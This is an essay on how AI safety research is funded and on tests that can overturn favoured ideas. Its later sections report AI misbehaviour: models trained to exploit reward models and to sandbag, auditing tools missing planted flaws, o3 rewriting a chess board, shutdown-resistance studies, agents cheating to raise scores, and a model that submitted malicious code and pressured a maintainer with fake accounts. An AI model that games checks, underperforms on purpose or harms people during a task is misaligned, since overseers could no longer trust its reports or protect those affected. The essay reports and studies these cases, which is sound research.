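The engineer goes first and funds the testing tool, and the theorist funds the theory project. Both do the same on their second turns. The engineer now values a third $50,000 for the tool at 4 and a first $50,000 for the course at 6, so the engineer gives the last grant to the course. The theorist funds the theory project again. The theory project ends up with $150,000, the tool with $100,000 and the course with $50,000. If the pair had averaged their values and spent the $300,000 together, the theory project would have received $100,000 and the tool $150,000.

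The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains that the process is therefore meant to fund whatever excites at least one recommender, even if it doesn't excite them all. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* shows the effect. That round had twelve recommenders in three groups, called the Main, Freedom and Fairness Tracks, plus a simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's estimates. MIRI received a recommendation of $1.6 million, with 97% from the Freedom Track and nothing from the simulated average. Kulveit's research group in Prague received $706,000, nearly all from the same track. A committee that needed broad agreement might have given both much less.

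The recommenders are not clearly independent of the existing circle. Two of the nine who agreed to be named in 2025, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, help lead MIRI. They served on the Main Track, which recommended only $46,000 for MIRI. Three of the six recommenders named in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* returned the next year. SFF's organisers say that three to six recommenders usually return, which preserves experience but limits turnover.

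SFF did recruit people with other backgrounds for its Fairness Track, including Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose work is closer to AI ethics. But the track's three recommenders directed only $1.8 million of the $34.3 million, or 5%, although they made up a quarter of the recommenders. The track's share rose to about 13% in 2026. The funder decides how much weight to give each recommender's judgement, so inviting outsiders does not guarantee them any money to direct.

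SFF publishes how much each project receives, but nobody appears to have measured whether the S-process chooses better projects than an ordinary foundation. Researchers could use SFF's records to identify the grants that only one recommender wanted and those that most of them wanted, wait five years, and then ask judges who did not know which group each grant came from to assess the results.

### The 2026 round

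In 2026, recommenders had about 200 proposals to consider, up from about 120 the year before, and SFF told them to expect about 30 hours of work. One recommender wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the required tasks took much longer, that the software was full of bugs, and that they had probably not read a single application in full. Another recommender's estimates implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, but that recommender changed them after the first one objected.

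SFF's organisers replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 proposals and had divided up the detailed work. Zvi, who was also a recommender in that round, thought the criticisms were valid but remained positive about the process overall. Even the critic guessed that the round's grants were probably worth more than half as much as those a better system would have made with the same budget, which suggests that the basic idea was useful despite poor execution.

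Slow decisions are another weakness. Applicants wait about five months, although some get faster "speculation grants" from a group of around 40 people with their own budgets. This group also acts as a gatekeeper, because an applicant normally needs a speculation grant to enter the main round, though recommenders can make exceptions.

SFF also struggled with disputes over political advocacy. In September its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty" and that SFF had not facilitated some grants its evaluators had recommended. SFF said it did not want to work with people who spread calls for violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. It created a panel of nine outside organisations to give non-binding opinions on disputed grants. Manifund names four of the nine. Three of those four, the Center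 for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, had received SFF recommendations in 2025, so they are not really outsiders, though they may still give good advice.

In October SFF withdrew a recommendation for Wentworth, who has criticized the field's preference for easy problems. It cited public statements that it called "contrary to the values of SFF", not his research. So an applicant who persuades a recommender still depends on the funders.

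The final balance between the Survival and Flourishing Fund's tracks differed from its plan. Its *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* gave the Main Track the largest expected budget, $10 million to $20 million, and estimated $2 million to $4 million for the Freedom Track. The Main Track directed $13.5 million and the Freedom Track $31.2 million. This flexibility lets persuasive recommenders direct more money, but applicants can't easily predict how much support a particular kind of work will get.

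### What an ordinary foundation does better

*Considerations against s-process philanthropy* compares the method with giving money to a foundation's permanent staff. A foundation can follow a grantee for years, promise future support, and offer money if the grantee changes its plans. It can also decide that a project should exist and search for someone to run it. One commenter pointed out that a recommender hired for three months can't do this.

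Habryka, who was building a rival system, argued that the S-process is better than a foundation at bringing out criticism. A foundation's employees share a reputation, so they have a reason to present a united front to the donor. Recommenders with different views can criticize one another's reasoning in front of the funder. This is plausible, but competing in front of the funder also gives recommenders a reason to say what the funder wants to hear. The competition works as a check only if the funder rewards people for finding mistakes.

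### Lightcone Commons and Manifund

Habryka's new platform, Lightcone Commons, keeps the basic method but drops several of SFF's requirements. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise, and applicants don't need a speculation grant first. No funder can veto another's grant, and funders who want the same project share the cost in proportion to how much they are giving away. If one funder has $3 million and another has $1 million, and both want to give a project its first $100,000, they pay $75,000 and $25,000. If only the smaller funder wants to raise the total to $150,000, it pays the other $50,000.

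According to *Lightcone Commons*, people can become evaluators only if a funder brings them in or Habryka chooses them. By November 2026 the platform had confirmed 15, including Yudkowsky, Soares, Ngo and Habryka. At least three had been SFF recommenders in 2024 or 2025. The evaluators disagree about a good deal, but most are well-known figures in the same community. According to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, Habryka's organisation chose evaluators for an earlier scheme partly because their networks included applicants or people who could vouch for applicants.

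Such networks help evaluators spot frauds and recognise good people who write poor applications. They also favour people evaluators already know. One grantmaker on the platform writes in *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* that they have generally preferred to fund people they had already seen doing good work.

Evaluators normally earn 2% of the money they direct, so one who directs $3 million earns $60,000. The fee pays for serious work that SFF's recommenders struggled to fit into their schedules, but it also rewards evaluators for attracting donors, whether or not their grants succeed. A funder could weaken this incentive by holding back part of the fee until someone had assessed the grants' results. By the start of November, the platform had not published a list of its first-round grants or any results.

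Manifund spreads decisions more simply, by giving "regrantors" their own budgets and letting each of them fund projects without anyone else's agreement, sometimes within days. In 2025 about $6 million passed through the site in 144 grants, an average of roughly $42,000. Because proposals on the site are public, outsiders can criticise a regrantor's choices. Manifund suits a beginner with an unusual idea better than a large foundation does, but a $42,000 grant will not support a team for long. Regrantors may also be insiders themselves, and Manifund reports the total and number of grants but no measure of how well the projects turned out.

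### Government and pooled funds

Governments could bring in evaluators with no stake in the existing community. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of more than £27 million. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Nobody has published how much each backer gives, so outsiders cannot tell how heavily the fund relies on companies whose methods its grantees may question.

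State control still makes some difference, because a civil servant does not depend on Anthropic's share price or Coefficient's next grant. But the staff come from a small field, and some of the institute's alignment team left to help found Resolution, now a Coefficient grantee. People who move between a public body and privately funded groups will tend to share assumptions, even if no company tells them what to support.

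The American programme AI Forge is probably more independent, because its money does not come from the usual donors and its universities have other sources of staff and prestige. The defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run it with the government's AI standards centre, and it funds university teams to study interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. However, the agencies choose those subjects, so a team with a wholly different approach may not fit. Awards in the second funding cycle are about $1.5 million for one year, which is generous but, unlike the Howard Hughes model, leaves little time for an idea that may fail at first. Abstracts for that cycle were due in November 2026, so its grants cannot yet have produced results.

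### Checks inside MATS

MATS decides both who enters the programme and which fellows get more time. An extension requires the mentor's endorsement, and reviewers also judge the fellow's work from the first 12 weeks without knowing whose it is. MATS (2026) calls this a double-blind review and says that about 75% of fellows continue. The extension decision matters because extensions account for roughly 60% of all the time fellows spend at MATS.

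Blind reviewers can protect a good fellow who is unknown or unpopular. They can do less for a fellow whose mentor dislikes where the project has gone, because the mentor's view still counts. In a field this small, reviewers may also recognize the mentor from the project's subject and method. MATS could estimate how much the blind review adds by checking whether reviewers' scores or mentors' endorsements better predicted the fellows' later research.

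MATS's new Residency is a more direct attempt to support ideas that current mentors do not pursue. MATS (2026) offers experienced researchers 6 to 24 months of support and will take up to 30 a year. One of the three tracks is only for people starting a new agenda or organisation, and MATS promises residents that they can take risks "without fear of unconventional outcomes". Another track suits academics moving from other fields but is also open to MATS alumni who are temporarily unable to join a frontier lab.

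The Residency could produce some of the field's most independent work or mainly extend the careers of people MATS already knows. A simple early measure would be the share of residents who have never worked with a MATS mentor or received money from its main funders. That figure isn't available yet because the first offers are due in late December 2026.

### The cost of more weak work

Each of these schemes funds some projects that an experienced central committee would have rejected, often rightly. In the S-process, one enthusiastic recommender can be enough to get a project funded. Regrantors have little time to investigate, and the Howard Hughes investigators produced more flops as well as more successes. This is a serious objection to these schemes, and to having many large funders, when a project might do harm.

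For ordinary research, a lower average quality can be worth accepting. Suppose a funder can make 20 equal grants. It thinks its favourite agenda has a 50% chance of being sound and a rival agenda, independently, has a 30% chance. Each grant to a sound agenda has a 20% chance of producing a method that works, and every grant to an unsound one fails.

| | All 20 grants to the favourite | Ten grants to each |
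|---|---|---|
| Expected number of successes | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Chance of at least one success | 49% | 59% |

Dividing the money produces more failures but a better chance of at least one success, as in Kitcher's example. The advantage would disappear if the rival had only a 5% chance of being sound, so the argument supports funding alternatives only if they are credible. It also fails if the second group of evaluators shares the first group's assumptions.

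The calculation depends on the assumption that researchers will recognise a success. In a field with weak tests, 20 projects could all publish encouraging results, and the ones with the best-connected supporters could still win the next round of grants.

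## Tests that could overturn a favoured idea

Tests are weak partly because an idea's supporters usually choose them and then explain the results. Some researchers have tried to reduce that control, for instance by having rivals agree beforehand on what would count against each side's idea.

### Two theories of consciousness

Scientists who study consciousness have plenty of data, but they still take more than 20 theories seriously. One reason is that their experiments rarely threaten the theory they favour. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) describes how Itay Yaron, a doctoral student at Tel Aviv University, surveyed more than 400 experiments. He could largely predict which theory an experiment would support from its design alone.

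In 2018 the Templeton World Charity Foundation began funding a series of adversarial collaborations, in which scientists with opposing views design an experiment together. The first, called Cogitate, compared two theories of consciousness. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a network of neurons influences itself, and is located mainly towards the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the front of the brain is essential to this.

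Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues published the results in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025). Supporters of both theories had worked with neutral researchers to register the predictions, the criteria for passing and what each possible outcome would mean. Neutral teams then collected and analysed all the data.

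The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols, each shown on a screen for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The teams measured blood flow in the brains of 120 people and the magnetic fields around the heads of another 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. Using three methods made it harder to blame an unwelcome result on the equipment.

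| Question | Integrated information theory's prediction | Workspace theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | Mostly at the back | At the front as well | Both areas held the type of image, but only the back clearly held which way it faced |
| What happens while the image is on screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The front responds briefly when the image appears and again when it goes | Some activity at the back lasted; the front responded to the start but not the end |
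| Which areas work in step? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The front and the areas that recognise faces or objects, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither theory; an exploratory one fitted the workspace theory better |

Each theory therefore failed a prediction that its own supporters had helped to write. The missing response at the front of the brain was particularly hard to explain away. None of the 655 electrodes there showed the predicted pattern in the main analysis, though the same analysis found it in ten electrodes elsewhere.

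The leading supporters didn't change their minds. Melanie Boly, who favours integrated information theory, said the results corroborated its overall claim and suggested that the missing synchrony might come from limited sampling. Her suggestion was reasonable, since only 12 electrodes were in the relevant visual areas, compared with 472 at the front. Stanislas Dehaene, the chief architect of the workspace theory, suggested that people's minds had wandered before the image disappeared. Kahneman, the psychologist who coined the term "adversarial collaboration", had warned the organisers to expect this, saying that opponents' "IQ leaps 15 points" when they meet an inconvenient result.

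Oscar Ferrante told The Transmitter (2025) that the project never aimed to convert the theorists. He hoped it would lead doctoral students to start new projects. Influencing newcomers is probably the most that such a test can do against lock-in, but the test is still useful, because newcomers can compare each theorist's explanation with what that theorist agreed to beforehand.

*(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* argues that the test's three predictions were all peripheral because they concerned brain activity, not the core of either theory. Ferrante and colleagues accept that a theorist could drop a claim about brain regions and keep the mathematics. They also declined to name a winner and set a lenient standard, under which a theory could often pass by being right about one feature of an image, such as its type.

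The process is also slow. Cogitate took seven years from the first workshop to publication, and in that time alignment researchers would see many generations of models replaced. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have only now set out how they will test the theories in other primates and mice, in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

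But agreeing on what the results would mean, which is the most useful part, need not take years. After the results of the 2025 tests of sparse autoencoders were out, Marks objected that the tests had measured the wrong thing. If he and the testers had exchanged a page of predictions first, they would have either settled on a test he accepted or learned early that he didn't accept theirs.

### Auditing games

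In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and others try to find it. Because the first team knows what the flaw is, it is hard to dispute afterwards whether a method found it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a game like this that Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ran at Anthropic. They trained a model to exploit the faults of reward models. The model had learned from invented documents that reward models give higher scores to, for example, recipes with chocolate in them, so it added chocolate even to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, and they could study the model's internal activity and training data as well as exchange messages with it. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed.

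All three winners relied on searching the training data, which outside auditors can rarely see. Later that year, Anthropic gave AI agents the same problem without the data. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%.

The UK AI Security Institute worked on a harder game, which Jordan Taylor and colleagues describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Sandbagging means doing badly on a test on purpose. A red team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, and a blue team tried to identify which ones but could not do so reliably. Methods that examined the models' internal activity looked promising at first but proved fragile. Training a model on a single correct answer restored a sandbagger's full performance, but it sometimes improved an honest model too, so an improvement was only weak evidence of sandbagging.

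Auditing tools can also share the flaws they are meant to find. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about a model's internal activity. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues made one model fixated on Italian food and another on military submarines, then built an oracle from each. Each oracle detected the other model's fixation but often missed its own. Twenty models with secret words showed the same pattern. The result is a good reason for the finders in a contest between teams to use tools built from a different model, although the experiment was not itself such a contest.

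Northeastern University plans a contest between a red team and a blue team to test interpretability methods. Researchers would learn most about lock-in if some blue teams used the field's favourite tools and others, with the same access to the model, used only simple ones. In Anthropic's game, the losing team had less access than the winners, so the result can't be used to judge how much the more sophisticated tools helped.

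Even in a well-run game, people plant only the flaws they know how to plant, and a flaw that arises by accident may look quite different. As with sandwiching, researchers therefore learn more from a failure than from a pass.

### Scheming and the apes

Some of the most widely reported claims in alignment research concern scheming, in which a system secretly pursues its own aims. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have tested these claims too loosely. All twelve authors listed the UK AI Security Institute as their affiliation, so the criticism came from inside the field.

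They compare the studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". Observers were thrilled, but nobody had calculated how often such a combination would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace shared their enthusiasm and hoped his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild apes.

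Terrace then recorded Nim's sessions, counted the signs and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's "sentence" of 16 signs was a repeated demand for an orange. Terrace published the results in 1979, and funders withdrew from the field. Overturning the idea took careful records and a believer willing to publish evidence against it, much as it later did with sparse autoencoders.

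According to Summerfield and colleagues, research on scheming relies too much on striking anecdotes. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had pretended to be blind to get a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who retold the story often left out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the browser.

Their second complaint is about controls. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did, which may show only that models follow instructions. In another, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a strong program. Summerfield and colleagues accept that result but point out that the study also counted some unexpected moves as hacking, when the model might just have played badly.

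In studies where a model resists being shut down, researchers often tell it to finish a task at all costs and also to switch itself off. A suggested control is to tell it instead to recommend one dessert and also mention that another is better. If the model wavers as often over desserts, its wavering over shutdown is poor evidence that it wants to survive.

The charge of overlapping authors is only partly right. Summerfield and colleagues don't count the overlap, but their reference list allows a rough check. A study of insider trading by a model had three authors, all of whom also worked on a well-known six-author paper about scheming. By Danchev and colleagues' measure, the two papers overlap by half. One of the three authors, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, also worked on a study of whether models can recognise tests. The chess study has no authors in common with these three papers.

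Summerfield and colleagues try to answer several objections that researchers who study scheming might raise. One is that a single case proves that something can happen, which matters to anyone worried about the worst outcomes. They respond that a tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may have made a mistake, and only a pattern of bad calls suggests cheating. Another objection is that models improve so fast that a study with every possible control would come out too late. They largely concede this, and agree that the comparison with apes breaks down here, but they think the field has sacrificed too much rigour for speed.

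The hardest objection to answer is that scheming could be catastrophic, so people should act on weak evidence. Summerfield and colleagues warn that lowering the standard of proof because the stakes are high invites groupthink. Both sides can be right, because a company can reasonably take precautions against a danger it thinks has a 5% chance of being real, as long as its researchers keep reporting that chance as 5%.

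### A controlled replay

The UK AI Security Institute later had to investigate an incident in one of its own security tests. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. During the test, the model had internet access and ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. The institute says no harm resulted.

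In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute reported that it had replayed the scenario, measured how often the model attacked and then changed the details. One innocent explanation was that the model had mistaken the target for part of a simulation, but the attack rate did not fall when the testers told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. When the testers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful.

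These results make ignorance a much less likely explanation, though the model may not have believed what the testers told it. They do not show that the model was pursuing a secret aim of its own, which scheming in the strict sense requires. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they might behave worse when they see no sign of a test.

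### Judging research before anyone has done it

All these checks need an experiment, and someone has to decide which experiments are worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well AI models make that choice. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety research. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other, with strong confidence. Models have to pick the proposal the researcher preferred.

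Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the worst about 41%. A model guessing on the 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so only Fable 5 did better than chance, and only slightly. Sarah Wang tested newer models in November and reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026) that two scored near chance and one below it.

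People are worse at this than the 77% figure suggests, because the benchmark left out most of their judgements. The table shows how often researchers agreed at each stage.

| Judgements included | Comparisons | Agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 370 | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 353 | 49% |
| Strong confidence only, after discussion | 65 | 68% |
| Final benchmark | 85 | 77% |

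Overall, the researchers agreed with one another about as often as if they had tossed coins. Discussion helped only with the judgements they were already sure of. The proposals may have been unusually hard to tell apart, since one model wrote them all. The researchers also had only about ten minutes for each proposal, according to a reader's estimate in the comments on *TASTE*. The schedule allowed 150 minutes of reading and discussion for every 15 proposals. Even so, funders often have to choose between proposals that look about equally good, and these results strengthen the case for drawing lots among them.

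The benchmark also has no independent standard of quality, because nobody carried out the proposals. The ten researchers came from MATS and a research centre called Constellation, and the model based its proposals on work by Anthropic's own fellows. The researchers' agreement may reflect real skill or a taste they all learned in the same place. If the field has a blind spot, a model that shares it could score 100%.

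When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' choices, the models often looked for which techniques a particular researcher liked and used those preferences as a rule. A funder that relied on such a model to sort applications would automatically favour the current experts' methods, possibly thousands of times a day.

### What agents can do when there is a score

AI agents do far better when a computer can mark their work. In the study by Chen and colleagues, agents beat 28 experienced researchers at reducing known faults. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original safety score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%. If the model had started at 40 out of 100, the agents would have raised it to 91 and the human researchers to 52.

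The agents reached that result by testing their ideas repeatedly, so the comparison reflects persistence as much as the quality of the ideas. But repeated testing has become cheap. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes an earlier project in which agents looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. After a combined 800 hours of work, they closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on correct labels. The whole project cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

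When a problem has no clear score, the agents have nothing to test their ideas against. If someone invents a score, the agents may raise it without solving the problem. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three such projects at Arcadia Impact, in which models often misunderstood the intent of a task and sometimes cheated blatantly to raise a score. Each project produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and people who read the logs often got the wrong idea of what had happened.

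*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that agents could convince people that a dangerous system is safe without intending to deceive them. Copies of one model share their training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten agents each have a 10% chance of missing a certain flaw. The chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they all have the same blind spot. More reports would then add little evidence, as with the overlapping teams that Danchev and colleagues studied.

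Cheap agents could also change what the field works on. When $22 buys an hour of progress on a measurable fault, companies and funders have a strong reason to choose measurable faults, even if other problems matter more. Wentworth complained that researchers work on problems where progress is easy, and agents make that work much cheaper while helping little with other problems.

The best response is probably to turn more of the vague problems into ones with an answer. An auditing game does this for the question of whether a tool can find hidden flaws. Something similar might work for research judgement. Agents could carry out some of the TASTE proposals, including ones the researchers disliked, and people who had not seen the scores could judge the results. If the researchers' favourites did no better than the rest, funders would have good reason to give expert taste less weight.
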